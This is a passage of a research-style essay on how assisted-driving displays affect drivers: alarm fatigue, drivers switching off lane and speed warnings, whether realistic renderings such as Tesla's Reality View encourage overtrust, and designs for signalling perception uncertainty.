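In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. When only 10% of alarms were true, they responded to about 16% of them by the second half. Manzey and colleagues describe ignoring the alarms as a rational choice here, at least if misses are not much worse than false alarms, even though the low response rate looks like severe fatigue. Someone who ignored every alarm would have been right nine times out of ten and had more time for the other task.

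In the second experiment, participants could open a heat image that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds and interrupted their other work. Even so, they checked most alarms when 90% were false, and nobody ignored more than 90% of them. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds in the third experiment made little difference. In the fourth, participants had a third task, and at the lowest reliability they went back to ignoring most alarms. Three of the 12 people in that condition ignored more than 90%. When 30% of alarms were true, checking was still the most common response, even with the third task.

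A driver can check a cue much more easily, by looking through the windscreen. This is the best reason to think visible errors need not tire her. But she is likely to be busiest at a crowded junction, where the screen also shows the most objects and probably the most flicker.

The participants also saw true alarms far more often than a driver would. The system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. At the lowest reliability, it therefore raised about 42 alarms per 100 containers, roughly 4 of them true, in a block of about 13 minutes. That is a true alarm about every three minutes, compared with one every five hours in the illustrative drive. The selective display, with 7.5% useful cues, is close to the lowest reliability that Manzey and colleagues tested, but the full display, with 0.5%, is far below it.

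Their results for the green light, which meant that a container was fine, suggest a possible benefit of visible misses. In the second experiment, participants checked almost none of the green lights when 98% of them were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. With the third task, participants checked only about 9% of the green lights when 93% were correct. People who know that an all-clear signal is sometimes wrong may keep checking it if they have time.

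Real air traffic controllers also kept responding to alerts when many were false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records of 497 alerts, 47% of them false, at five control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore true ones more often or respond to them later. In many cases they had acted before the alert came. This is reassuring about people who are already watching the traffic and don't depend on the alert, but less so about a driver whose attention has drifted. The comparison is also limited because an alert that is right about half the time is a much better signal than a flicker on a screen.

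Imperfect warnings can also help distracted drivers. In *Imperfect vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers*, 43 people drove a simulator while doing a second task. When the less reliable system sounded an alarm, they left a larger gap to the car ahead. With more reliable systems, they came to depend on the warnings and drove closer. Some visible unreliability may therefore protect against overtrust, although the warnings in that experiment had a specific meaning, that the driver was too close.

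### Warnings that drivers switch off

Drivers have received frequent and often needless warnings for years. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, checks which systems are on in cars brought in for servicing. According to The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017), lane departure warning was on in 51% of 938 cars and blind-spot monitoring in 99%. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* says lane alerts can go off fairly often in normal driving when no danger is imminent, and that beeps seem to annoy people more than vibrations do.

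IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that lane systems were on in 87% of nearly 2,400 cars, up from a low figure eight years earlier. Many systems now used vibration instead of beeps, almost all could steer the car back into its lane, and drivers often had to go through a menu to turn them off. The rise therefore doesn't show that drivers had come to believe the warnings, and the earlier figure wasn't clear evidence of alarm fatigue either.

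British drivers still switch a good deal off. Passingham, in *Is technology ruining new cars?*, reports a January 2025 survey of 1,584 car owners for the consumer organisation Which?. Among drivers with each system, 46% switched off speed assistance at least some of the time, 42% lane-keeping assistance, 34% automatic emergency braking and 30% blind-spot monitoring. In Australia, according to University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives*, one in five owners of cars with such features has switched at least one off. (These surveys rely on what drivers remember, while IIHS recorded the actual setting on one day, so the figures are not directly comparable.)

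Some of these drivers have good reasons. One woman told Which? that her car had shown a limit of 80 mph in a 30 mph zone and had steered unnecessarily when she crossed the centre line to pass parked cars. Passingham adds that a single incident can destroy a driver's faith in a system. Such a loss of trust may be excessive, but it differs from alarm fatigue, which develops gradually after many needless signals.

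The comparison between audible and visual warnings is more relevant to driving screens. In the 2024 study, visual speeding warnings were on in 71% of cars and audible ones in 14%. Drivers evidently tolerate silent signals much more readily. But IIHS also warns that drivers can easily miss purely visual alerts, which may be partly why they leave them on. A carmaker therefore can't tell whether drivers respond to a display from how many leave it on.

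Passingham's account offers a little evidence that drivers learn from a system's errors. He drove 11 cars in three months and writes that he soon got used to each car's quirks and knew where to pay extra attention. He thinks even faulty systems keep drivers attentive. But he is a professional reviewer who was looking for faults, and the mistakes he describes changed how the car behaved or what messages it gave him. A figure that flickers on the display while the car drives normally gives an ordinary owner much less reason to pay attention.

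### From warnings to a continuous picture

The basic finding of the alarm studies probably applies to screens. People can learn that a signal predicts nothing even if it is silent, and they should learn this fastest about flicker that has no visible cause and no effect on the drive. The strength of the effect is much less certain, because the experiments used signals that were hard to overlook, with true alarms minutes apart.

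Jansen and colleagues provide the only evidence on longer exposure to a faulty picture. Three days of it did not raise their participants' workload, but those participants had nothing to do except watch. A driver with alarm fatigue would glance at the screen less often over several weeks, or would glance at a flicker but no longer check the road afterward. None of the alarm experiments measured either sign. Carmakers whose cars have a driver-facing camera could measure both.

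A driver has to be looking at the screen to see a brief flicker, unless the movement catches her eye. Suppose she looks at it for 3 minutes in each hour of the illustrative drive, and each cue lasts a moment. She then sees about 2 of the 40 cues, which is hardly enough to exhaust anyone and far fewer than the 1,000 alarms in a nurse's shift. But she also sees a useful cue only once in 100 hours, or about once every three months if she drives an hour a day. By then she may well have decided that the flicker means nothing.

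## Whether realistic renderings make the car seem more capable

A carmaker can filter out meaningless flicker and draw a cleaner picture, but drivers may then assume that a better picture means a more capable car. Tesla's Reality View, which uses a neural network to generate film-like views of the street, has made this concern more pressing.

The argument that realistic renderings lead drivers to rely too much on the car has three steps. Drivers judge how well the car perceives the road by how good its picture of the road looks. Those who think it perceives well rely on it more, for example by looking away for longer. They then rely on it more than its driving justifies. Any of these steps could fail. A driver may admire the graphics without thinking better of the car, or think better of it and still watch the road. If she does rely on it more, she may only be correcting for having trusted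 it too little before.

### Four meanings of "polished"

People who call a display polished may mean that it is steady, complete, photographically realistic or attractive. In a steady display, figures don't jump, vanish or change type unless the real objects do. A complete one shows everything around the car that matters for driving. A photographically realistic one looks like a photo or film of the street, and an attractive one is pleasant to look at. A display can have any one of these properties and lack the other three.

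| Property | A display with only this property | What a driver might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Steadiness | A grey bar that stands for the car ahead and never wavers | The software is sure of what it shows |
| Completeness | Garish boxes around every detection, however weak, all flickering | Anything missing from the screen isn't there |
| Photographic realism | A grainy, shaking picture from one front camera at night | The software recognises what the picture shows |
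| Visual appeal | An elegant line drawing in which a few nearby cars fade in and out | A company that designs so well also programs well |

The camera picture is as realistic as a display can be, but it involves no perception software. A cyclist appears in it whether or not the car has detected her, so its realism doesn't show how well the car perceives the road.

Completeness raises a different problem, because drivers get few chances to learn that a nearly complete display leaves anything out. Suppose a driver checks 20 pedestrians against the screen. If the display leaves out 1 in 10, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one omission. If it leaves out 1 in 1,000, the chance is 2%, and she may well stop checking.

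Real displays mix the four properties. Tesla's display became steadier when the company fixed its rendering bug, but it looked no more like a photograph. Reality View is far more realistic, but its kerbs and lettering sometimes drift, so it is less steady in that respect than the stock models it replaced. If an experiment found more trust in one of the two, nobody could tell which property was responsible.

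### A miniature world in a garage

In one of the most closely related experiments, Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues parked a Volkswagen Passat in a garage and projected films of city driving onto the wall in front of it, filling the view through the windscreen (*Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving*, 2017). Thirty people, 26 years old on average, sat in the car and imagined that it was driving itself. Each took three seven-minute rides.

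Each ride had a different display, which seemed to float above the bonnet. One showed only the car's indicator arrows. Another showed a cartoon chauffeur who greeted the passenger with a wave and glanced at nearby objects and traffic lights. The third was a "world in miniature", modelled on Tesla's display at the time. It showed a simple 3D model of the road and the car, with symbols for traffic lights, close objects and danger.

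On a questionnaire after each ride, participants' average trust on a scale from 0 to 4 was 2.9 with the miniature world, 2.7 with the chauffeur and 2.4 with the arrows, but these differences were not statistically significant. When participants compared all three displays at the end, they clearly trusted the miniature world more than the arrows. The differences between the chauffeur and the other two displays had p-values of 0.024 and 0.039, both above the stricter threshold of about 0.017 that is usual for three comparisons.

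The closing comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because people rating three displays side by side can easily guess what the researchers are interested in and may favor the display that offers the most. The safety ratings are more convincing because the miniature world already scored significantly higher than the arrows right after the rides, at 3.0 against 2.4.

However, this experiment did not isolate realism. The miniature world was a stylised model, not a photographic scene, and it gave passengers far more information than two arrows did. Haeuslschmid and colleagues made the chauffeur and the miniature world react to the same events, but the chauffeur's glance to the right shows less about where a cyclist is than a symbol on a map of the road does. Participants also found the miniature world easier to understand and better looking. Any of these differences could have raised their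 trust.

The way the display was made is more revealing, because no software perceived anything. A person had driven the car in the films, and the designers animated the miniature world to match, so the extra confidence in the "autopilot" came entirely from the animation. Participants' response was reasonable, since a picture that keeps matching the street is some evidence of competence, but they couldn't tell whether the car's software or an animator had produced the match.

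Some participants, however, said they felt safer with no display at all, and two of the thirty wanted none in their own car. Others judged the car by its driving and took its caution as a sign of uncertainty. Participants could not take over the driving, so the experiment did not measure how much people would rely on the car.

### Attractive screens in assisted driving

The most relevant evidence for drivers who must supervise the car concerns visual appeal. *In UX We Trust* (Frison, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019) investigates how the looks and usability of a car's interface affect people's perception of automated driving. *The DAUX Framework* (Frison, 2020), a thesis, builds on that work and also covers the higher levels of automation.

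Using a driving simulator, Frison found that an interface's looks and usability affected how secure drivers felt in assisted driving. She calls this effect wrong, because a well-designed screen doesn't make the car drive any better, and she warns that unjustified security can lead to fatal overtrust. She recommends that the car always show drivers how well it is currently performing. She adds that carmakers have to offer a pleasant experience to compete, but must also prevent the overtrust it may encourage.

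This supports the idea that drivers judge the car partly by its screen. It does not show that photographic realism has the same effect, since an interface can be attractive without looking like a street. Feeling secure also does not necessarily lead drivers to look away from the road.

The films from Ulm support the same conclusion, though less consistently. In one experiment, viewers rated identical driving lower when the display was more detailed, and in another they rated it slightly higher, so adding detail can either raise or lower people's opinion of the driving.

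Some evidence suggests that people do not judge a car simply by how realistic the picture looks. *Context-Based Interface Prototyping* (2024) compared real footage of a ride with a computer-generated version. Seven participants said that the realism of the people and surroundings influenced their trust in the situation, but this did not match their trust in the vehicle. When discussing the vehicle, six of them mentioned its movement. The real one seemed heavy and stable, whereas one participant said the computer-generated one seemed to glide sideways.

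These are comments rather than measured effects, and the study varied the whole scene instead of a screen in the car. The real footage also gave people good reason to trust the vehicle, because it showed that the vehicle could operate safely in the real world. Still, steady movement may affect people's opinion of a car more than realistic trees do.

No published experiment seems to have varied the realism of a car's display while keeping both the driving and the displayed information the same. It would not be hard to take the detections from one simulated drive and draw them for some drivers as grey blocks and for others as a photographic street, with the same positions and delay. Researchers could then measure how long drivers look away and whether they take over when the car fails.

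### Camouflaged targets in realistic terrain

The best-known experiment on realism and reliance comes from military displays. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and search for targets camouflaged in terrain shown at two levels of realism. For some targets, a cue marked the target's location, and these cues were either always reliable or 75% reliable.

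The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. People relied more on the cues when the terrain was more realistic, but only if the cues were reliable.

A more realistic picture led to greater reliance on an automated aid, which seems to support the argument about cars. But *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), an earlier report that appears to describe the same experiment, states that realism did not directly influence trust in the display. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) attributes the greater reliance to the targets being harder to see in the more realistic scenes.

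People may have relied on the cues more because the search had become harder, without thinking any better of the system. The experiment separates realism from added information better than the garage experiment does, because it used the same kind of cues at both levels of realism, but it doesn't separate realism from difficulty. With only 16 people, half of whom watched while the other half steered, it could also have missed a modest direct effect of realism on trust.

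This explanation does not apply to the road, because a realistic screen doesn't make a pedestrian harder to see through the windscreen. But realism could make the screen harder to check against the road. A missing pedestrian is fairly easy to notice when the screen shows only five figures on a plain grey road, but harder to notice in a generated street full of trees, shadows and shop windows. A driver who finds the comparison too much work may stop making it and rely on the car by default. Nobody has tested this in a car, but realism could increase reliance this way even if the driver's opinion of the car stayed the same.

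People also relied more on cues that were right. This was sensible, but it caused problems with unexpected targets that had no cue of their own. A supervising driver faces a similar risk when the car handles familiar traffic well and then fails to detect something unusual.

### Confidence in one's own eyes

Realistic displays can also give people too much confidence in themselves. Smallman and St. John's *Naive Realism* (2005) uses its title to mean misplaced faith in people's ability to get information from realistic displays. Someone with this faith expects to understand a picture at a glance and notice whatever matters in it, even if she doesn't trust the radar or software behind it.

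Smallman and St. John base this idea largely on studies for the US Navy, whose displays have to show many ships and aircraft at once. In one group of tests, people worked with either miniature 3D models of the craft or flat military symbols. They preferred the models and expected to do better with them, but they identified the symbols better when they had to name, remember or search for objects.

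One reason is that many real aircraft look alike, so faithful models of them look alike too, whereas designers had made the symbols easy to tell apart. Perspective can also make two models seem to point in the same direction when one aircraft is flying level to the south-east and the other is descending to the east.

Perspective also distorts distance. When a camera looks along a flat road, an object's width on the screen is proportional to 1/d, where d is its distance from the camera. The height on the screen of a short stretch of road is roughly proportional to 1/d². A car at 40 metres therefore looks a quarter as wide as it does at 10 metres, but a metre of road looks about a fifteenth as high. Smallman and St. John found that people tend to assume both shrink at the same rate. Someone who assumes this would take a metre of road at 40 metres for about 27 centimetres, and would think the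 gap between two distant cars much shorter than it is.

Reality View's virtual camera produces this kind of perspective, as did Tesla's older display with its stock models. The distortion comes from the viewpoint, so it would remain even if every car were drawn as a grey block. Unlike a naval operator, a driver can also see the real gap through the windscreen.

The findings about noticing changes are more worrying for someone who supervises a car. People actively watching a busy display sometimes did little better than chance at detecting changes, and they overestimated how well they could do it. Smallman and St. John tried two remedies. A plain table listing the changes cut response times by as much as 80% and eliminated misses. An instant replay, which many participants and colleagues expected to help, was worse than no help at all, because people missed new changes while watching old ones.

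The comparison of models and symbols comes fairly close to separating the effect of realism from that of information, since both represented the same kinds of craft. But "realism" there includes perspective as well as detail. The tests also measured preference and performance, not whether people thought the underlying data were better, so the studies don't show that a realistic street makes drivers overrate the car's perception.

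They do suggest another way a driver could come to rely on the car too much. If she believes she would notice at once when the picture was wrong, she may feel safe giving it only a quick glance. Overestimating her ability to spot errors would then have much the same effect as overestimating the car.

Smallman and St. John report that simplified, slightly caricatured icons scored well on both preference and performance, so people can like a display that doesn't look like a photograph. In cars, Colley and colleagues cite a study in which participants rated a symbol with text on a head-up display as enough to convey critical information, such as animals crossing. Photographic realism may therefore add little when a driver needs such information.

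### When more reliance is too much

Whether a rise in reliance amounts to overtrust depends on how much the driver already trusted the car. Suppose a car can handle 97 of 100 junctions, and Anna expects it to handle 90 while Ben expects 98. If a more realistic rendering raises both expectations by 2, Anna's moves closer to the car's actual ability and Ben's moves further above it.

| | Expected before | Error before | Expected after | Error after | Error after if the car now copes with 99 |
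|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | 7 too low | 92 | 5 too low | 7 too low |
| Ben | 98 | 1 too high | 100 | 3 too high | 1 too high |

The same picture makes Anna's view of the car more accurate and Ben's less so. Ben's case is the dangerous one because he now believes the car never fails at junctions. Average trust alone would not reveal this. If the update that improved the picture also improved the driving, as in the last column, Ben's view is no less accurate than before.

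None of the experiments on realism made this comparison between people's reliance and what the system could do. Yeh and Wickens came closest, because they controlled how reliable the cues were, but the extra reliance they found with realistic terrain was on reliable cues. No direct evidence supports or contradicts the last step of the argument.

Drivers can overtrust a car without realistic graphics. The US road-safety regulator had found Tesla's drivers insufficiently engaged well before Reality View, when the screen still showed stock models. Any effect of realism would add to this existing problem, and may be small.

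### First reactions to Reality View

What reviewers wrote in the days after Reality View appeared is opinion, and it can't show whether the view causes overtrust.

DaSilva, who complained in her headline that the view competes with the road, also counts it among Tesla's party tricks. Her complaint is about attention. A driver could stare at the screen because it is entertaining, without overestimating how well the car drives. That might be just as dangerous, but it would need a different remedy, because telling the driver about the car's limits would not make the screen less interesting.

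Nedelea is more favourable. He thinks a parking manoeuvre in a test by Sawyer Merritt shows the value of the graphics, because they give the driver a much better idea of what is around the car and what it will do next. deCourville adds that the view can help people find a parking space when they are driving themselves, though he concedes that some will find it superfluous. He also suggests that the feature may make Tesla's driving software worth considering for anyone curious about paying $100 a month for it, which would mean buying the software partly for how its display looks.

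The critics and the admirers may both be right, because they have different situations in mind. During a two-second look at the screen, a car travels 2.8 metres when parking at 5 km/h and 56 metres at 100 km/h. Much of what Nedelea praises also does not require realism. For example, the screen helps the driver by marking the chosen parking space, which a line drawing could do equally well.

Drivers can fill the screen with Reality View, split it with the map, or show the map instead. To learn how the view itself affects drivers, Tesla would have to assign these displays at random for a few weeks, because people who choose the map probably differ from those who choose the film-like view. It could then use the cameras that watch drivers to compare how long each group looks away from the road.

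### What a better picture may get right

A flawed rendering can also make a car seem less capable than it is. A driver who saw the old rendering bug make cars jitter on Tesla's screen may have stopped using a system that would have served her well. In assisted driving, such undertrust is usually less dangerous than overtrust, because a suspicious driver tends to keep watching the road.

*EMMI* (2022), a paper on interfaces for automated cars, argues that too much or wrong information could leave people unsure what the car is doing and make them lose trust in it. This claim is not a test result, but it fits the complaints about wrong and unstable markings in the films from Ulm.

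Photographic realism can also backfire. Bruder, Browne and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Factors Influencing Trust and Reliance with Augmented Reality Systems*, note that computer imagery laid over the real world often fails to match it, which may make the system less believable to users. Haeuslschmid and colleagues describe a similar risk with lifelike avatars, which can raise users' expectations and then lose their acceptance by falling short. A road sign whose letters melt as the car approaches may strike a driver as odder than a missing sign on a plain grey road. In that case the realistic display would sometimes reveal that its picture is unreliable, though not that the car has misread the sign.

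Drivers may also be right to infer better perception from a better picture. Suppose a carmaker releases 20 updates, and 10 of them improve perception. The picture improves in 6 of those 10 and in 3 of the other 10. A driver who sees a better picture can then raise their estimate of the chance that perception improved from 50% to 67% (6 in 9), so the picture is modest evidence. If the carmaker starts improving the graphics in every update, the picture stops being evidence, because it gets better whether or not perception does.

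The new vehicle models Tesla added to its display in 2022 and the bug fix of 2024 improved the drawing, while Version 15 introduced Reality View and also upgraded the software that interprets the camera images. According to Nedelea, Tesla trained that software on millions of internet videos and says the new version is better at spotting potholes, small animals and debris. Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, but it has not published the starting figure, so owners can't work out how often they will still need to step in.

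An owner who sees the new view and decides that the car perceives more than it used to may therefore be right. What the picture contains is better grounds for this than how it is drawn. If a branch lies across the lane at night and appears on the screen, that is some evidence that the cameras and the encoder picked it up. The texture of its bark shows only how well the picture model has learned to draw trees.

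## Ways to show unreliability without showing every error

A carmaker has options between drawing every perception error and filtering them all out. The car can show how reliable the whole system currently is, or mark only the uncertain detections that could affect the drive. The carmaker can also explain to drivers why errors happen, or adapt the display to each driver.

Supervising drivers need this kind of help because they are expected to monitor the system as well as the road. *UN Regulation No 171* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe [UNECE], 2024), which took effect on 22 September 2024, governs the approval of assisted-driving systems in the countries that apply it. Under its introduction, drivers are responsible at all times and must permanently monitor both their surroundings and the system's performance. They can see their surroundings through the windscreen, but they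 can judge the system only by the car's movements and displays.

The rules about the system's limits are still changing. The Spanish edition of UN Regulation No. 171, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), includes amendments that took effect on 26 September 2025. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists proposals from April 2026 that would revise the paragraphs on system boundaries, the conditions in which the manufacturer designs the system to work.

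### One signal for the whole system

The simplest of these displays is a gauge. The software combines what it can measure about visibility, lane markings and its own detections into one number, which the screen shows as a bar, a colour or a symbol.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested a heartbeat gauge in *Automation Transparency*. Thirty-four people sat in a simulator and looked for targets on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes. One group had the heartbeat on the instrument panel. It ran at 50 beats per minute in clear air and at 140 when fog cut visibility to about 90 metres, and the panel flashed red for half a second each time the rate increased. In the thickest fog, the car signalled the driver to take over seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

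| Average | Without the heartbeat | With the heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision during the takeover | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |
| Time until the driver first steered, braked or accelerated | 2.36 s | 2.09 s |

The differences in the first two rows are significant, and the one in the third is not. So the heartbeat didn't make people react measurably faster, but they avoided the vehicle with more room and less swerving. At 70 mph, the extra 1.1 seconds is about 35 metres. But the study had so few people that the published figures are compatible with a benefit of anywhere from 0.1 to 2.1 seconds.

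People who saw the heartbeat had already started to watch the road before the request. In the last 40 seconds before it, when the fog was thick, they spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road than in the previous 40 seconds, when it was clear. The share of time they spent looking at the tablet fell by the same amount. The other group could see the same fog through the windscreen, but their glances and trust did not change significantly with it. They apparently did not realize that fog is a problem for the car too, although the researchers had told everyone that such systems can fail.

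The gauge also took attention. People looked at it for 12% of the time before the request and reported more effort. They particularly disliked having to keep checking it for changes. To reduce this effort, Kunze tried peripheral signals, including lights and seat vibrations. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) instead compares three ways of showing uncertainty on a head-up display, meant to guide people's gaze back to the road while they are busy with something else.

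The test conditions were ideal for the heartbeat gauge. Its rate followed the fog exactly, and the only failure came when it was beating fastest. A gauge in real use would sometimes beat slowly before a failure, or quickly when no failure followed. The car in the test also asked the driver to take over, which a car with assisted driving may not do.

### What a single signal hides

A gauge has to combine many confidence scores into one number. Suppose the software is tracking 20 objects, 19 of them with a confidence score of 0.95 and one, a pedestrian ahead, with 0.40. The average is 0.92, so a gauge that shows the average hardly moves, even though the score is low for the object that matters most. A gauge that shows the lowest score would drop to 0.40. But if each object has an independent 2% chance of scoring that low at any moment, at least one of 20 objects will do so about a third of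 the time. In town, the gauge would be low so often that drivers would soon ignore it.

Under either rule, the driver can't tell what caused a low confidence reading. It might be a faded lane marking, which calls for hands on the wheel, or a half-hidden cyclist, which calls for a foot over the brake.

Kunze split the signal into two symbols, one for steering and one for speed and distance. Twenty people drove with this version and with a single symbol. Their only task was to monitor the car, which failed without an alarm four seconds before a collision. The shortest time to collision averaged 1.39 seconds with two symbols and 1.20 with one in a curve, and 2.28 and 2.25 on a straight road. Neither difference was significant. Ten people preferred two symbols, eight preferred one and two were undecided. Those who preferred one often called the extra detail unnecessary.

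This experiment is unusually close to assisted driving because the failures were silent and the driver had no other task. But everyone had some kind of signal, so the experiment can't show whether having one helps.

People who learn that one function is unreliable may also trust other functions less. Kunze describes an experiment by Keller and Rice in which 36 people watched two gauges, each with an automated aid that warned of faults. When one aid was perfect and the other was not, people monitored both gauges about equally well, as if the poorer aid had lowered their trust in the perfect one. A driver who sees that the car has low confidence in its lane detection may likewise start to doubt its brakes.

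A compromise is to show the state of each sensor. Kunze reports that Large and colleagues did this in green, amber and red during five simulated commutes. In an emergency on the fourth day, people with the display were looking at the road with a hand on the wheel sooner than people without it. Such a display can show a driver that the front camera is working poorly, but not which pedestrian it may have missed.

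### Why trust can rise or fall while takeovers improve

The two oldest experiments of this kind agree about takeovers and disagree about trust. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a drawing of an unsure face, which appeared on the instrument panel when the situation was unclear. Besides leaving drivers more time before a collision and raising their trust, the face seemed to make them more aware of the situation and of the system's fallibility. (One later paper by Kunze's group says the time to collision was lower with the face, but this seems to be a slip, since the original abstract reports an increase.)

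Helldin and colleagues, also in 2013, showed seven bars instead, one for each level of uncertainty. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster than drivers who didn't, but they trusted the car less.

One possible reason is that average trust depends on the mix of conditions in a drive. Suppose drivers without a signal rate their trust in the car at 80 out of 100 in all conditions, and drivers with a signal rate it at 90 in clear weather and 50 in fog. On a drive that is 90% clear, the signal raises average trust from 80 to 86. On a drive that is half fog, it lowers average trust to 70. In both cases the drivers with a signal are equally wary in fog, when they have to take over. The ratings in the heartbeat experiment partly fit this pattern. Trust fell as visibility worsened only among people who had the heartbeat, but their trust in clear air was not significantly higher than the other group's.

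The form of the signal may also matter. Kunze cites research in which human-like features made people trust machines more. A heartbeat is less human-like than a face, which could explain why it didn't raise trust. The face also appears only now and then, so the panel is empty for most of the drive, and drivers may take this to mean that all is well, whereas bars constantly remind them that the car can be unsure. Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

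In Helldin's experiment, drivers with the bars also spent longer looking away from the road and doing other things. This is a benefit in highly automated driving, where people can relax when the bars are high and still respond in time, but a hazard in assisted driving. An assisted driver has to watch the whole time, because the bars don't change when the system fails silently.

Beller and colleagues and Helldin's group both compared giving drivers a signal of unreliability with giving them none. Their results support giving drivers a signal, but neither group tested one against a raw display, so the results can't show that drivers learn more from a gauge than from flickering figures.

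### Doubt marked on the object

A mark on the object itself shows the driver where to look. If a pedestrian detection is uncertain, the screen could draw the pedestrian faintly, with a dashed outline or in a different colour, and leave everything else plain.

Marking every doubtful object would bring back most of the harmless cues that tire drivers, so the software needs a way to select the doubts that matter. The most thorough test is to run the planning software twice, once with the doubtful object and once without it. If the car would drive the same way in both cases, the object needs no mark. The same test can compare possible types when an object's type is in doubt. A parked van that might be a lorry would need no mark, but a cyclist who might be a pedestrian would need one if the difference changed when the car had to slow down.

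A test that needs less computation marks a doubtful detection only if the pedestrian could reach the car's planned path before the car gets there. A car at 50 km/h reaches a point 40 metres ahead in 2.9 seconds. A pedestrian 3 metres from the path, walking at 1.5 metres per second, could reach it in 2 seconds, so the display marks the detection. At 6 metres, he would need 4 seconds, so the display leaves him out. But a child running at 3 metres per second covers those 6 metres in 2 seconds, and the display leaves out the child too if engineers assume walking pace. If they assume running pace for everyone, the strip of pavement in which the display marks doubtful detections doubles in width, from 4.3 to 8.6 metres.

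Designers also have to decide what the mark should look like. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, showed 46 people pictures of a road with coloured shapes laid over it. Half of the display concepts concerned steering, with shapes along the lane, and half concerned the distance ahead, with bars across the lane. For each of 11 visual properties, people sorted three versions by urgency. The table gives the average scores for some of these properties, where 1 means that people agreed completely on the order.

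| Property | Along the lane | Across the road ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Strength of the colour | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Transparency | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Speed of flashing | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sharpness of the edges | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Coarseness of the pattern | 0.75 | 0.52 |

Hue did best, and people also liked colour and animation. They made these judgements at a desk with plenty of time, so the results show which marks are easy to understand, not which ones a driver notices at a glance.

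Fading a pedestrian as his score drops would make him look less important just when the driver should watch him more closely. Map designers often use paler colours for less certain data, but Kunze and colleagues point out that in a car, more uncertainty means the driver should be more attentive. Their participants also tended to read stronger colours as more urgent. A coloured outline avoids the problem with fading. Some drivers can't tell red from green, so it makes sense to change a second property along with the colour, as Kunze and colleagues did by making the red symbols on the instrument panel shake.

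The best evidence for putting the mark on the object comes from an experiment that Kunze summarises. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested an aid that helps soldiers tell friends from unknown people. The aid showed its verdict as a colour, and its current reliability either inside the same symbol or in a separate one beside it. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the two were together. They also did better with a grid of small squares, more of which were filled in when the aid was more reliable, than with a pie chart. Finger and Bisantz found that people could match coarsely pixelated symbols to the right level of uncertainty, and on some measures performed better with these symbols than with percentages.

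*Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023), from the Ulm group, applies the same idea to predicted movements. None of this work involved supervising a car that could fail, so it is still unknown whether marks on objects help drivers to step in.

The marks miss some errors. The software can't mark a pedestrian it never detected, and it won't mark one it has confidently misclassified as a post. If its confidence scores are too high in the dark, marks will be rarest where they would be most useful. In Yeh and Wickens's camouflage experiment, cues drew people's attention away from uncued targets, and a bright outline around a pedestrian could similarly draw a driver's attention away from an unmarked cyclist nearby.

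### Explaining the errors

People forgive errors more readily when they know the reason. Dzindolet and colleagues showed this in 2003 in experiments that Kunze summarises. Participants judged whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, and an automated aid gave its own verdict. After seeing the aid make mistakes, participants distrusted it, even if it was reliable. When the researchers explained why it might make mistakes, trust and reliance recovered.

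Trust recovered regardless of the aid's real reliability, so only some of the restored trust was deserved. Suppose a person working alone is right about 80 of 100 pictures, and an explanation makes her follow the aid on 60 pictures instead of 30. Her total correct rises from 83 to 86 if the aid is right 90% of the time, but falls from 74 to 68 if it is right only 60% of the time. She gets the same explanation and feels equally well informed in both cases.

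Dzindolet's group also showed participants bar charts of how many mistakes they and the aid had each made, which helped them match their trust to the aid's reliability. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested a soldier-identification aid whose blue light reliably meant a friend, but whose red light could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend. People used the aid better when the researchers told them its reliability as a percentage. Drivers need to know how often errors happen as well as why, so explaining the causes is not enough.

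A good explanation names a condition the driver can see for herself. If the car tells her "The front camera is facing a low sun," she can watch more closely now and relax when the road turns. An explanation like "The software sometimes confuses shapes" mainly makes the error sound reasonable, without helping her decide when to watch more closely. Researchers could distinguish useful explanations from excuses like this one by measuring trust in several conditions. A useful explanation should lower trust when the camera faces a low sun and restore it elsewhere, while an excuse raises trust everywhere. By this test, the explanation in Dzindolet's experiment worked at least partly as an excuse.

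Explanations might also slow alarm fatigue. In Lees and Lee's experiment, drivers kept responding to unnecessary warning tones when they could see what had triggered them. A short message beside a flickering figure could explain the flicker when its cause isn't visible from the driver's seat.

But the software often has no record of what caused an error. If the explanation is always the sun, the driver will stop worrying at dusk, when dark clothes become the bigger problem. An explanation shown during a critical moment also gives the driver one more thing to read, while one shown after the drive can only help with the next failure.

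### A display fitted to its user

Viewers of the films from Ulm disagreed about almost everything on the screen, so it might help to give each person their own display. But Colley and colleagues note that people who choose the settings themselves may end up with symbols that overlap or barely stand out from the street. In their experiment with 74 Americans, they therefore used an algorithm for much of the work of fitting the display to each person.

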